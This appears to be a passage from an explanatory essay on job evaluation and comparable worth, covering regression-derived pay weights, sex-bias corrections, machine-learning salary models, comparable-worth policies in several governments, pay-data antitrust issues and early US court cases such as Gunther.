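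Declaring the weights does not stop the old hierarchy from influencing the results, as Idaho found when it adopted the Hay system. GAO reports that the first results, in 1975, caused controversy because they upset existing relationships between ranks and between headquarters and field staff. Agency heads identified 525 of about 1,100 job classes as possibly wrong, and new committees changed the relative ranking of nearly all of them. Some of those changes probably corrected real mistakes. But because Idaho had fixed its weights, the pressure to preserve the old hierarchy affected the ratings instead. The scheme still changed pay, and some clerical jobs got raises of up to 30% in the first year.

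### Deriving the weights from existing pay

An employer that does not want to argue about weights can look for the ones it already uses. It rates a sample of jobs on each factor, records what they pay, and fits the equation

pay = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is a job's level on factor i, and bᵢ is how many dollars one more level of that factor adds to pay when the other factors stay the same. The constant a is the starting amount to which the factors add. The statistical technique, multiple regression, finds the values of a and the b's that minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted pay. If one of the factors is months of training and its b is $20 a week, the equation predicts that a job needing 12 months of training pays $200 a week more than an otherwise identical job needing 2.

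The employer can then use the b's as weights. If every factor has the same levels, dividing each b by the sum of the b's gives that factor's share of the total weight. If the only two factors are responsibility, with a b of $4, and emotional effort, with a b of $2, their weights are two-thirds and one-third.

Employers have good reasons to do this. Besides causing less disruption to customary pay, the equation gives a wage for a new job and shows which existing jobs pay well above or below what their content predicts. An employer that uses local wages instead of its own can also be fairly confident that it can recruit. Unions and managers who would never agree on how much a night shift should count may accept that the employer already pays a certain amount for it.

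In *Minority Report*, his dissent from the National Academies committee's 1981 findings, the industrial psychologist McCormick argued that going rates reflect the supply of and demand for people who can do a job, and that they are the only practical basis for comparing different jobs. He added that anyone who says the market undervalues women's jobs must believe in some underlying scale of value, because otherwise a claim of bias would have no objective basis.

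His method starts with a questionnaire about tasks or basic behaviours, which an analyst completes for a sample of jobs. Regression then puts a money value on each item, and the employer prices its other jobs by adding up the values of the items they contain. This final step requires no judgment about worth. The method can also expose unequal pay. McCormick cites a 1972 study in which Jeanneret used such a questionnaire to sort a utility company's jobs into pay grades, and found that men earned more than women in jobs in the same grade. Similar studies at another utility and at a savings and loan organisation found appreciable differences, and those two employers later adjusted the women's salaries.

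In the preface to *Women, Work, and Wages* (Treiman and Hartmann, 1981), the committee answered that institutions and traditions influence wages too much for anyone to treat them as the result of neutral market forces alone. (Whether market wages are a fair standard is a question for the next step, when the employer turns scores into money.) McCormick's point about an underlying scale is a good one, but the scale can come from the employer's own criteria instead of the market.

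The derived weights also depend on technical choices that few people outside the pay department will notice. In the National Academies committee's example, if an employer fits the equation to its best-paid manual jobs and worst-paid office jobs, the features of manual work will get unusually high weights and those of office work unusually low ones. Another such choice is whether to define a job's pay as the minimum, the midpoint or the average of what people in it earn. Leaving out a feature that affects pay distorts the other weights, and measuring a feature badly makes it look less important than it is.

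Davis and Sauser (1991), in *Effects of Alternative Weighting Methods in a Policy-Capturing Approach to Job Evaluation*, compared five ways of weighting factors on 71 managerial and service jobs at a university, using two job evaluation instruments. On the instrument whose factors overlapped heavily, all five methods predicted pay about equally well. On the second, regression and two other methods predicted pay better than the weights a committee had declared. The methods also produced substantially different wages and grades, which suggests that methods with similar overall accuracy may still treat a particular job differently. The committee's lower accuracy counts against its weights only if the aim was to reproduce what the university already paid.

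### How derived weights hide underpayment

Suppose that fair pay at a hospital, in dollars an hour, is 6 + 4R + 2E, where R is the job's level of responsibility and E its level of emotional effort. No real employer has such a formula, but assuming one lets us see what the regression misses. Suppose also that the hospital pays its men's jobs fairly and its women's jobs $6 an hour too little.

| Job | Mostly held by | R | E | Fair pay | Actual pay |
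|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Men | 4 | 1 | $24 | $24 |
| Storekeeper | Men | 3 | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| Care assistant | Women | 3 | 4 | $26 | $20 |
| Receptionist | Women | 2 | 4 | $22 | $16 |

An analyst who fits the regression to actual pay gets

pay = 8 + 4R

with a weight of zero for emotional effort. The equation predicts all four wages exactly. By the usual test it is a perfect model, and it gives the hospital no reason to think that anyone is underpaid. The care assistant and the storekeeper have the same responsibility and the same pay, so everything looks consistent.

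The weight is zero because every job with high emotional effort is also a women's job. The women's jobs are three levels higher on emotional effort, which ought to add $6, but the underpayment takes exactly $6 away. In real data the two amounts would cancel less exactly, but the underpayment would still lower the weight. The committee warned that if women's jobs pay less, the weight on any factor that differs between men's and women's jobs will reflect some of that pay gap. Someone who then uses the derived weights to check the hospital for discrimination is comparing its pay with a standard derived from that same pay.

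### Two corrections

The committee proposed adding the percentage of women in each job to the equation:

pay = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + cF

F is the share of a job's holders who are women, and c is the difference in pay between an all-women job and an all-men job with the same levels on every factor. If c is negative, the employer pays less for the same job content when women do it. Including F in the equation keeps that difference from being built into the other weights.

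This would not help the hospital yet. Its women's jobs all score 4 on emotional effort and its men's jobs all score 1, so the regression cannot separate the effect of emotional effort from the effect of the holders' sex. The four wages fit equally well if emotional effort is worth nothing and there is no penalty, if it is worth $2 a point and the penalty is $6, or if it is worth $5 a point and the penalty is $15.

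Now suppose the hospital also employs security guards, mostly men, who spend their shifts calming frightened and angry visitors. Their job has R at 2 and E at 4, and pays $22. With this fifth job and with F in the equation, the regression gives

pay = 6 + 4R + 2E − 6F

which recovers both the fair weights and the $6 penalty. The hospital needs the guards and the extra variable together. If it adds the guards but leaves F out, emotional effort still gets a weight of zero, and the value of a level of responsibility drops from $4 to about $2.30. A model that ignores sex can therefore produce worse weights than one that includes it, provided the employer then sets F to the same value for every job when it calculates pay.

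The committee's other correction was to fit the equation only to jobs held mainly by white men, assuming that discrimination does not lower their pay, and to apply the resulting weights to every job. In the example, fitting the equation to the technician, storekeeper and guard gives 6 + 4R + 2E. Without the guard, the two remaining men's jobs have the same level of emotional effort, so they can't be used to estimate how much it adds to pay. The committee recognised that the weights may not suit other jobs if those jobs differ a lot from white men's.

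The corrections would also cost the hospital different amounts. The table assumes one person in each job. For the percent-female correction, it sets F to the average across the five jobs, as the committee suggested.

| Job | Current pay | After the percent-female correction | With white men's pay as the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | $24 | $21.60 | $24 |
| Storekeeper | $20 | $17.60 | $20 |
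| Security guard | $22 | $19.60 | $22 |
| Care assistant | $20 | $23.60 | $26 |
| Receptionist | $16 | $19.60 | $22 |
| Total | $102 | $102 | $114 |

Both remove the $6 difference. The percent-female correction keeps total pay the same by cutting the men's pay, which few employers would be willing to do, while the white men's standard raises total pay by nearly 12%. The committee also suggested a milder version that adjusts each job's current pay only by the estimated penalty. That would preserve pay differences unrelated to sex, such as a premium for a hard-to-fill job.

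An employer can object that c might reflect something the equation omits. For example, if some jobs need mathematics and men hold most of them, leaving mathematics out makes the penalty look too big. The committee accepted the point but put the burden on whoever designs the scheme to name and measure any such factor. That seems right, because otherwise an employer could explain away any result by appealing to an unmeasured factor.

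### What happened in New York

In 1981 the committee called its corrections completely untried. Donald Treiman, who co-edited its report, then helped test them on New York State's employees. For *The New York State Pay Equity Study*, Steinberg, Haignere and colleagues (1986) sent questionnaires about job content to nearly 37,000 workers and got more than 27,000 back. They averaged the answers within each job title and fitted the equation to the salary grades of 1,601 titles.

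Fifteen features of the jobs accounted for nearly 90% of the variation in grades. The table shows some of the weights. Each is the difference in salary grades between a job with the highest score on a feature and one with the lowest, other features being equal. One grade was worth about 5% of salary.

| Feature | All jobs | All jobs, corrected for share of women and minorities | White men's jobs only |
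|---|---|---|---|
| Education required | 11.8 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Experience required | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Management and supervision | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Communication with the public | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.4 |
| Unfavourable working conditions | −2.1 | −3.1 | −4.4 |

Stress and contact with difficult clients had no effect on grades once the equation allowed for the other features. Contact with the public had a negative weight: among jobs that were otherwise alike on the questionnaire, those with more public contact were in lower grades. New York had presumably never decided to pay people less for dealing with the public, and a committee that had to declare its weights would have found this one hard to defend.

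All-women jobs were two grades lower than all-men jobs with the same measured content. The average upward adjustment for the underpaid titles under study was 1.6 grades (very roughly 8% of salary) with the percent-female equation and 2.9 grades (very roughly 15%) with white men's jobs as the standard. The white men's standard was based on only 464 titles, and only eight of those came from the administrative and institutional units, where most of the women's jobs were. That standard had the political advantage of being easy to explain, but raising women's jobs to it could leave jobs that men and women shared as the lowest paid. Iowa had used the percent-female correction for its adjustments, and Minnesota had used the male pay line.

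The last row of the table shows a limit of both corrections. Dirty, hot or strenuous work lowered a job's grade, most of all among white men's jobs, and sex discrimination within those jobs cannot explain that. The state may have been paying less for low-status work whoever did it, or the questionnaire may have missed something that such jobs had in common. Removing the effect of sex from the weights does not give stress or hard physical work a positive value. Steinberg and colleagues noted that the state could choose different weights for these features, which would mean declaring the weights.

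The choice of job evaluation method can also affect how much an employer appears to discriminate. Madigan and Hoover (1986), in *Effects of Alternative Job Evaluation Methods on Decisions Involving Pay Equity*, applied six methods to 206 state jobs and found that both the ranking of the jobs and the estimated bias against women's jobs depended on the method. An employer that reports one estimate should say how much it changes under another reasonable method.

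### Machine learning on past salaries

A machine-learning model trained on past salaries is policy capturing with more variables. The developer supplies facts about each job or worker, along with the salary, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions are close to those salaries. In general terms,

pay = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) + error

where f is whatever function the training produces. Regression is the case in which f is a + Σ bᵢxᵢ. Like grading software trained on existing grades, the model will reproduce any underpayment in its data, and a more flexible f will do so more closely.

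Developers often leave sex out of the data to prevent this. But *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) points out, in discussing hiring, that an algorithm can bring the bias back through proxies, which are variables correlated with the one removed. Emotional effort was a perfect proxy in the hospital example. A model with thousands of variables, including job titles and career breaks, will usually contain many other proxies.

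The main change from regression is that there may no longer be a list of weights to argue about. It takes only one extra term to see why. If pay depends on two factors and also on their product,

pay = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂

then one more level of the first factor adds b₁ + b₃x₂, an amount that depends on the second. The Hay charts already worked a little like this, because they score problem solving as a percentage of know-how. With one such term, people can still follow the calculation. A neural network can contain so many that no single number describes what a factor is worth.

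This complexity may be worth accepting because employers pay for combinations of skills. Ji, Sun and Zhu (2025), in *Enhancing Job Salary Prediction with Disentangled Composition Effect Modeling*, give the example of a front-end developer, who builds the part of a website that users see. If the job is at an AI company and also requires some knowledge of AI, it may pay more than an ordinary front-end job but less than an AI specialist's. A separate weight for each skill would not capture this well.

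Their model, trained on job postings, is meant to account for combinations of skills while still showing how it reaches its predictions. It picks out several groups of skills from a posting and compares them with typical skill groups learned from the whole market. Each typical group has its own effect on salary, which can vary with things such as the city and the date. The model weights each effect by how closely the posting matches that group, then combines the weighted effects to predict a salary. On four sets of real salary data, it predicted better than the existing methods that Ji and colleagues compared it with.

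The hospital could use such a model to see which bundle of skills lowered the predicted pay for a care assistant, which is much better than getting an unexplained number. But the value of each bundle still comes from the pay in employers' advertisements. If employers advertise low pay for patience, lifting and personal care, the model will give that bundle a low value. The effect is similar to the zero weight for emotional effort, except that the hospital can see it.

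When nobody can read the weights, an auditor can measure them from outside by changing one input at a time, as in the job-title test for grading software. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this approach and found that an AI-related job title raised predicted salaries by about 10%. For the hospital, the auditor could raise emotional effort by one level in every job and record how the predicted wages change. The auditor should look at the changes job by job, because the model could reward emotional effort in managers and ignore it in care assistants, and an average might hide the difference. Some of the altered jobs may also be unlike anything in the training data, which would make their predicted wages unreliable.

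Greater accuracy does not remove the need for such checks. A model that leaves out a feature can still predict well if other features are correlated with it, but its estimate of what each feature contributes may then be wrong. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024) used CAREER, a large model of people's work histories, to predict wages 10–15% better than standard economic models did. The researchers warned that using such a model to estimate the unexplained pay gap between men and women could worsen the problem of omitted variables, so they trained it further to reduce that bias instead of the prediction error.

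An employer can also combine declared and learned weights. Developers can constrain many kinds of model so that a higher level on a chosen factor never lowers the predicted wage. This constraint would have prevented New York's negative weight for contact with the public, but it would still have allowed a weight of zero. If the hospital wants emotional effort to count for more than it does in market pay or the hospital's own past pay, it has to set a minimum weight itself, which will make the model predict its old salaries less accurately.

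## Turning a job's score into a wage

With its weights settled, the hospital has scored the care assistant at 696 points and the technician at 684, close enough to treat the two jobs as tied at about 690. It now has to turn points into dollars, which most employers do with a wage line. They plot the scores of a few familiar jobs against what other employers pay for those jobs, fit a line, and use the line to set wages for their other jobs.

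### Fitting the line

Practitioners call the familiar jobs benchmark jobs. Killingsworth (1990), in *The Economics of Comparable Worth*, describes them as jobs that many employers have, with stable content and pay that responds readily to the outside market. They should range from the easiest work to the hardest. Suppose the hospital picks four. The going rates in this example are invented.

| Benchmark job | Points | Going rate | Wage on the line |
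|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | 390 | $17.50 | $17.00 |
| Care assistant | 690 | $19.00 | $26.00 |
| Technician | 690 | $32.00 | $26.00 |
| Ward manager | 990 | $35.50 | $35.00 |

Regression, the same technique that derives weights from existing pay, gives the line

pay = 5.30 + 0.03 × points

so each extra point is worth three cents an hour. A pharmacy clerk's job with 500 points would pay $20.30, even if the hospital had no survey data on pharmacy clerks.

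Employers usually divide the line into grades to avoid arguing over every point. If each grade pays the rate at its midpoint, $26 an hour for 640 to 739 points and $29 for the next grade, a job with 740 points pays $3 an hour more than a job with 739, though the line puts them three cents apart. The typical rating error in Madigan's study, about 42 points, changes pay by only $1.26 an hour on the line but can easily move a job into another grade. Employers can soften the jump by giving each grade a pay range that overlaps with its neighbours'.

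### Choices behind the line

The wages depend heavily on which jobs the hospital chooses as benchmarks, even though the formula looks like simple arithmetic. If the hospital drops the care assistant, the line rises and both of the tied jobs pay $28.33. If it drops the technician instead, both pay $24. The hospital could reasonably defend either choice by arguing that care assistants are unusually badly paid or that technicians are unusually scarce.

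In practice, employers can be much more casual than this. *Program Evaluation Criteria Applied to Pay Equity in Ontario* (Gunderson and Lanoie, 1999) describes a case in which an employer and its employees' representatives drew their line through just two jobs, the highest-paid and the lowest-scored. They divided it into 30-point bands, with a 96-cent pay difference between bands. The tribunal found no evidence of why they had chosen 30.

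The hospital must also decide which employers' pay to survey. Its care assistants might leave for a nursing home or a supermarket, and its technicians for a factory. Surveying only hospitals would miss some of the employers it competes with for staff. But if it surveys a different set of employers for each job, it builds the pay differences between those industries into its own wages.

A "going rate" summarizes many wages. If half of the surveyed technicians earn less than $32, the median is $32, and the 75th percentile might be $35. Some employers aim for the median in most jobs and a higher percentile in jobs they consider critical. That may help them recruit, but calling a job critical is a judgment about its worth that isn't included in the factors or the weights.

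An employer can score all jobs on the same basis and still convert equal scores into different wages. Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, did this openly in its 1939 manual, part of which Killingsworth reprints. The company scored women's jobs on the same basis as men's, then put them on a lower wage curve. Its stated reasons included women's shorter stay in industry and "general sociological factors not requiring discussion herein".

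Finally, the employer needs a policy for jobs whose market rate is far from the line. At $26, the hospital would struggle to hire technicians, who can get $32 elsewhere. It could pay them a $6 premium, record it separately from the grade and review it every year. For care assistants, the market rate is $7 below the line, so the hospital could pay $26, $19 or something in between. If it follows the market in both directions, it has gone back to market pricing, and the points affect pay only for jobs missing from the survey.

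### The case for following the market

McCormick, the dissenter on the 1981 National Academies committee, would have seen the $13 gap between the two tied jobs as a sign that the points were wrong. He thought the most effective job evaluation plan was usually one whose scores closely matched prevailing rates, though he accepted that worth and pay were imperfectly related. Such a plan, like weights derived from existing pay, can't show whether the pay it matches is fair.

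The stronger argument is that a job's score leaves out demand for the work. In Gunderson and Lanoie's example, French and Spanish translators need the same skill and effort, so their jobs should get the same score anywhere. But employers in Canada need more French translators, and employers in Miami need more Spanish ones. If both jobs must pay the same, an employer may get too few applicants for one and too many for the other.

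Workers' preferences also affect wages. Adam Smith argued that butchers earned relatively high wages because the work was brutal and unpleasant. Killingsworth replies that this assumes everyone dislikes butchery equally. If enough people don't mind it, employers can fill every job without paying extra. He compares setting wages by job evaluation to setting the price of fruit by its vitamins and calories. On this view, care work could pay little because plenty of people like it, even without discrimination.

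The argument shows that unequal pay for equal points is not, by itself, proof of discrimination, but it cannot show that any particular wage is free of discrimination. Killingsworth read the statistical evidence as showing that discrimination by employers was a major cause of the pay gap, but he objected to comparable worth as the remedy. He likened it to a tax on employing people in women's jobs, with the proceeds going to those who keep their jobs. Every employer pays that tax, including those that have never discriminated. He preferred enforcing equal opportunity laws, which penalize employers for treating equally qualified men and women differently.

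The National Academies committee had already argued that equal opportunity would work slowly, because opening technicians' jobs to women helps a school leaver more than it helps a nurse of 45 who has spent years training for her job. The nurse may not want a different job, and better access to other jobs does not raise her pay as a nurse.

### What else a market wage contains

If employers value work less because women do it, an occupation's pay should fall after its share of women rises. Another possible explanation for the low pay of women's occupations is that employers prefer to hire men, and men leave when an occupation's pay drops. In that case, the share of women should rise after pay falls.

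Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, used US census data from 1950 to 2000 to test whether a rising share of women lowers an occupation's pay, and whether lower pay raises the share of women. They compared each occupation with its own long-run average, which removes the effect of any characteristic that stays constant. They also controlled for workers' education, likely experience, race and region, and for the occupation's earlier pay. When an occupation's share of women rose, its pay was lower ten years later for both men and women. They found very little evidence of the reverse.

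The estimates imply a modest effect. If an occupation went from 20% to 50% women, its pay would be roughly 1% to 4% lower a decade later, depending on how the researchers grouped occupations and whether they measured men's or women's pay. In another version of the analysis, occupations that were at least two-thirds female later paid 6–10% less than mixed ones.

This is good evidence that the order of events fits undervaluation, but it does not prove that employers' attitudes caused the lower pay. The skills an occupation needs may change along with its workforce, and education is only a rough measure of skill. The researchers also did not control for the number of people in each occupation. When women enter an occupation, more people may compete for its jobs, which can lower pay even if nobody thinks less of the work.

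The pattern has also become harder to see. *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction* (2018) found that the simple association between an occupation's share of women and its pay had faded to insignificance by 2015. When the analysis took education into account, the association had instead grown stronger. Women had moved into occupations that require more education, and the pay for education had risen. These changes hid the fall in pay that followed women's entry into an occupation.

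Old pay decisions can last for decades. Levanon and colleagues cite a 1999 study of California's civil service by Kim, who found that an occupation's pay in 1931 still affected its pay in 1993, even after allowing for outside market wages that year. A pay survey that includes such an employer will partly reflect those old decisions, along with current supply and demand.

Market wages can also reflect an employer's power. Suppose a hospital is the only large employer in town and employs ten care assistants at $19 an hour. To attract an eleventh, it must offer $20 and raise the other ten to $20 too. Hiring her therefore costs the hospital $30 an hour, which is her $20 wage plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten. If her work is worth $26 an hour to the hospital, it won't hire her.

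Now suppose a rule sets the wage at $20. The hospital has to pay the first ten that much anyway, so the eleventh costs only $20, and it does hire her. In a market like this, a higher wage can increase employment, up to a point. In a town with many competing employers, the same rule would be more likely to reduce employment. An employer or a government cannot tell from theory alone which kind of market it is in, so the results of actual policies matter.

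### Governments that put scores first

In the 1980s several American governments used job scores to raise pay in low-paid jobs. They differed in which jobs they compared, and that choice greatly affected the raises. Suppose our technicians are mostly men and our care assistants mostly women. If the law requires a women's job to pay the same as a men's job with the same score, the care assistant's wage rises from $19 to $32. If it requires the average wage for all jobs with that score, her wage rises to $25.50.

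Sorensen (1990), in *Wage and Employment Effects of Comparable Worth*, reports that Minnesota used the pay of men's jobs as its standard, while Iowa, Washington State and the city of San Jose used the average pay for all jobs. Iowa and Washington also gave raises to any job below that average, including men's jobs. She estimated that in Iowa this cut the improvement in women's pay relative to men's from about eight percentage points to four.

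Politics can change a pay model after the jobs are scored, as it did in Iowa. According to Orazem and Mattila's *Comparable Worth and the Structure of Earnings*, the state told its consultants to ignore market wages, on the grounds that private employers' pay reflected discrimination. A committee set the weights independently of the ratings but changed them twice after seeing the results. The plan it recommended in April 1984 would have raised pay for 10,751 employees and lowered it for 7,300.

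The committee suggested freezing the pay of the second group instead of cutting it, which is called red-circling. Orazem and Mattila estimate that this would have raised the initial cost from $16.6 million to $24 million a year. The union opposed any cuts, and the state wanted to spend less. The two sides agreed that nobody's pay grade would fall and that the raises would be smaller, at a cost of about $18.8 million.

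Before the reform, women on the state's payroll earned 78.1% of what men earned. The original plan would have raised that to 86.2%, but the compromise raised it to 81.8%. A later paper, *The Implementation Process of Comparable Worth* (Orazem and Mattila, 1990), found that some of the gains originally meant for women had gone to union members and supervisors. The state had scored the jobs without reference to the market, but bargaining power then strongly influenced who got the money.

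Minnesota came closer to its original aim. Sorensen estimated that its policy raised women's pay by 10.7% and men's by 0.3%, which took women's pay from 72% to 79.5% of men's. Killingsworth got a similar figure for relative pay with a different method, though his data covered only three of the four rounds of raises. The table gives the main estimates for the governments that acted on their scores.

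| Government | Pay compared with | Effect on women's pay | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Men's jobs with the same score | Up about 10% relative to men's | Women's jobs 3.5% lower relative to men's jobs; all state jobs 0.3% lower |
| San Jose | All jobs with the same score | Women's jobs up 5.8% relative to men's jobs | Women's jobs 6.7% lower relative to men's jobs |
| Iowa | All jobs with the same score | From 78.1% to 81.8% of men's pay | No estimate from these studies |
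| Washington | All jobs with the same score | From 80% to 86% of men's pay, 1983–87 | Less growth in jobs that got bigger raises |

The employment figures are differences from what researchers think would have happened without the policy. Minnesota's state workforce grew from 30,669 to 33,489 between 1981 and 1988, and Sorensen estimated that it would have grown by 90 more jobs without comparable worth. Killingsworth's 3.5% is a larger effect on a narrower group. A state can hire fewer clerks and more engineers without changing the total much.

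Sorensen cites a study by Kahn that makes Killingsworth's loss in San Jose less certain. The study found that the city's workforce had grown faster than those of all the comparable cities except Palo Alto, though it might have grown even faster without the policy. In Washington, the policy may account for only about half of the six-point gain in women's relative pay, because women's relative pay also rose by three percentage points among workers outside the state government over the same years.

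Killingsworth thought it unlikely that anyone in Minnesota or San Jose had lost a job because of the comparable-worth raises. Both governments phased them in over several years, while employment was growing. He called comparable worth "the lion that squeaked" because it raised pay less than its supporters hoped and therefore did less damage than its opponents feared. In 1986, all-women jobs in Minnesota still paid 7.8% less than all-men jobs with the same score.

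In 1972, Australia applied the principle of equal pay for work of equal value to its national system of minimum pay rates, called awards. Killingsworth estimated that the decision had raised women's award rates by 9.9% relative to men's by August 1975. Women's employment as private employees fell by 6.9% relative to men's. Both effects had disappeared by 1982. A one-off adjustment can fade if the bodies that set pay afterwards return to their earlier practices.

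### Ontario's private employers

These American policies covered public employers, which can raise taxes or cut other spending to pay for them. Ontario went further in the late 1980s by covering private employers too. Its law applies to workplaces with ten or more employees and counts a job as a women's job if at least 60% of its holders are women. Employers must compare each women's job with a men's job of equal value and raise the women's pay if it is lower. Nelligan Law, a Canadian law firm, notes that employers may not comply by cutting the men's pay.

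Matching each women's job to a single men's job can be unfair. Gunderson and Lanoie point out that the men's job may happen to be unusually well or badly paid for its score, so two women's jobs with almost the same points can get very different raises. Another method raises the pay for each women's job to a line fitted through all the men's jobs. This avoids relying on one comparison, but it also removes pay differences among the women's jobs that had nothing to do with sex. A woman in a job with 600 points might get a raise of $6,000 a year while a colleague in a job with 550 gets none.

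A third method fits separate lines to men's and women's jobs and raises the pay of every women's job by the distance between the lines. This preserves the existing pay differences among women's jobs, so a job that was badly paid compared with other women's jobs remains so.

Many women's jobs had no men's job of similar value to match. For these, the province added a method that extends the men's line down to scores at which the employer has no men's jobs. The estimate gets less certain the further the line goes beyond the data. Gunderson and Lanoie give the example of a $4,000 raise that should perhaps have been $1,000 or $10,000.

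In the private sector, only about a fifth of women's jobs received pay adjustments, which totaled less than 1% of payroll. In the public sector, about two-fifths of women's jobs received them, at 2.2% of payroll. Employers also spent money on administration. Small businesses in one survey cited by Gunderson and Lanoie spent an average of $5,400 on consulting fees and about $4,000 on raises.

Baker and Fortin's *Comparable worth in a decentralized labour market* (2004) found no effect of comparable worth on overall wages in women's jobs or on the gap between men's and women's pay. It also found substantial lapses in compliance among smaller firms, where most people work. Poor compliance probably doesn't fully explain the lack of effect, though. An earlier version, *Does Comparable Worth Work in a Decentralized Labor Market?* (2000), looked separately at the parts of the economy that had complied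 fairly strictly. Any gains there for women in women's jobs were very modest, and the clearest effects were slower wage growth for women in men's jobs and men in women's jobs.

We can therefore learn little from Ontario about how large raises would affect private employment, because few private employees got one. There are only scattered signs that raises led to job cuts. A consultant told Gunderson and Lanoie that an organisation with a fixed budget and an all-female staff had cut jobs to pay for the raises. At a hospital they studied, some staff thought managers had reduced the number of regular nurses after the nurses' pay rose substantially.

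The evidence supports employers raising wages gradually, paying a separate and visible premium for scarce skills, and checking a few years later whether the gap has come back. It does not show that departing from market rates must cause serious job losses, or that an employer with several competitors could raise a wage by a third without losing any jobs.

### When employers share one benchmark

All of these methods require the hospital to find out what other employers pay. It once did that with an annual survey. Vendors such as the payroll company ADP and the software company Pave now build benchmarks from their customers' pay records, and software can turn those benchmarks into a recommended range for each job. These data are more recent and usually more accurate than survey answers, and a small employer can learn from them that it has been underpaying people.

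The same data can help employers hold wages down together, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose a hospital raises technicians' pay from $32 to $34 an hour to fill its vacancies. It gains staff if the other hospitals take a year to notice. But if their software shows them the change within days and they match it, the first hospital gains hardly any applicants and all the hospitals have higher wage bills. A hospital that expects this has less reason to offer the raise.

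A shared target can have a similar effect. Suppose five hospitals pay technicians $28, $30, $32, $34 and $36, and all decide to aim for the median. The two lowest-paying hospitals raise their pay to $32, and the two highest-paying freeze theirs. The median then stays at $32 for as long as everyone follows the rule, even if technicians become scarcer. The lowest-paid technicians have gained, but no hospital is trying to outbid the others. If all five aimed for the 75th percentile instead, the lowest three would raise their pay to $34, but the target would then stay there.

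The risk is greatest when the data are recent and detailed, a few employers dominate the local market, and only employers can see the figures. If workers could see them too, a technician could use them to decide which hospital to apply to.

American antitrust law treats an agreement between employers to fix wages as a crime. In April 2025 a federal jury in Nevada convicted a home healthcare executive of conspiring to fix nurses' pay. Exchanging pay data is not automatically illegal, and its legality usually depends on whether it harms competition. In healthcare guidance issued in the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge a pay survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure came from at least five employers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it.

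Employers in other industries came to treat those conditions as a safe harbour. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Officials worried that software could now draw competitively useful information even from data that met the conditions.

The Justice Department had already acted against one exchange of pay data. In 2022 it sued three poultry processors, Cargill, Sanderson Farms and Wayne Farms, and a consultancy that ran pay surveys for the industry. It alleged that the companies had shared information about current and future pay for their plant workers. The processors settled and agreed to pay $84.8 million in restitution.

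In January 2025 guidelines on business practices that affect workers, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department warned that exchanging pay information through a third party or an algorithm can be illegal, even if employers remain free to ignore the wages the software recommends. This matters for pay tools because vendors often stress that the customer makes the final decision.

A case about rents suggests what limits the government might seek on pay software. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under the proposal, RealPage could no longer use competitors' non-public data when recommending a rent, and any such data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. Those terms don't bind pay vendors, but an employer can ask its own vendor how old the data are, how many employers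 each figure is based on, and whether a competitor's private pay records affect the wage the software recommends.

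## What courts decided when scores and pay disagreed

The hospital now has a written record that the care assistant's and technician's jobs score about the same, yet it pays care assistants $19 an hour and technicians $32. Most of the care assistants are women, and whether the scores help them win a discrimination claim depends largely on where the hospital is. In a series of cases between 1980 and 1986, American federal courts decided that an employer's own scores were not enough to win such a claim. British and New Zealand law lets employees base a claim on a comparison between different jobs, though New Zealand made such claims much harder in 2025.

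### Two American statutes

The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires an employer to pay men and women equally for equal work in the same establishment. An employer can defend a pay difference by showing that it results from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of a worker's output, or "any other factor other than sex". A woman who sues under the Act does not have to prove that her employer meant to discriminate. But Congress rejected "comparable" in favor of "equal", as the Tenth Circuit recounted in *Lemons v. City and County of Denver* (1980), so a care assistant cannot use the Act to claim a technician's wage.

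Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is broader than the Equal Pay Act because it bans sex discrimination in pay without mentioning equal work. Ahmuty (1983) notes in *Pay Equity*, a report by Congress's research service, that Congress added sex to Title VII without committee hearings and gave little thought to how the two laws fitted together. Senators then added the Bennett Amendment, which allows a pay difference under Title VII if the Equal Pay Act "authorized" it.

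Employers argued that the amendment allowed a woman to bring a pay claim under Title VII only if a man doing equal work earned more. Employees argued that it merely gave employers the Equal Pay Act's four defences. On the employers' reading, a woman whose job had no male counterpart could not sue over her pay even if her boss admitted underpaying her because of her sex.

Employees can prove discrimination under Title VII in two ways. In a disparate treatment claim, the employee has to show that the employer intended to treat people differently because of their sex. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The employee shows that a neutral-looking rule, such as a minimum height for prison guards, excludes or harms far more women than men, and the employer then has to show that the business needs the rule. Few employers put in writing that they intend to underpay women, so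 the cases below depended largely on whether employees could use disparate impact, and on what counted as evidence of intent if they couldn't.

### Nurses in Denver and jail guards in Oregon

Denver set its employees' pay by surveying what other local employers paid for benchmark jobs, including graduate nursing, so its nurses earned about as much as others in the area. Denver's nurses sued because they thought that employers everywhere had underpaid nursing as women's work, and that the city was copying the underpayment. They wanted the city to compare them with its administrative staff instead.

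The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the relationship between nurses' pay and other pay "obviously a product of past attitudes, practices, and perhaps of supply and demand", but it ruled for the city. Denver had acted in good faith and paid equally for equal work, and the judges thought courts had no authority to weigh every job against every other. They were unwilling to enter what they called "a whole new world for the courts" until Congress told them to.

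The nurses had only asserted that their work was worth as much as the administrators', but in the U.S. Supreme Court case *County of Washington v. Gunther* (1981), four women who had guarded female prisoners in Washington County, Oregon, said that their employer had already evaluated their jobs. They alleged that the county had valued their jobs at about 95% of the male guards' pay but paid them only about 70%, while paying the men the full evaluated worth of their jobs.

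The women could not win a claim of equal pay for equal work, because the trial court had found that each male guard supervised more than ten times as many prisoners and that the women spent much of their time on clerical work. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that they could still sue under Title VII. The majority reasoned that the Equal Pay Act's ban on unequal pay does not "authorize" anything, so the Bennett Amendment must refer only to the Act's four defences.

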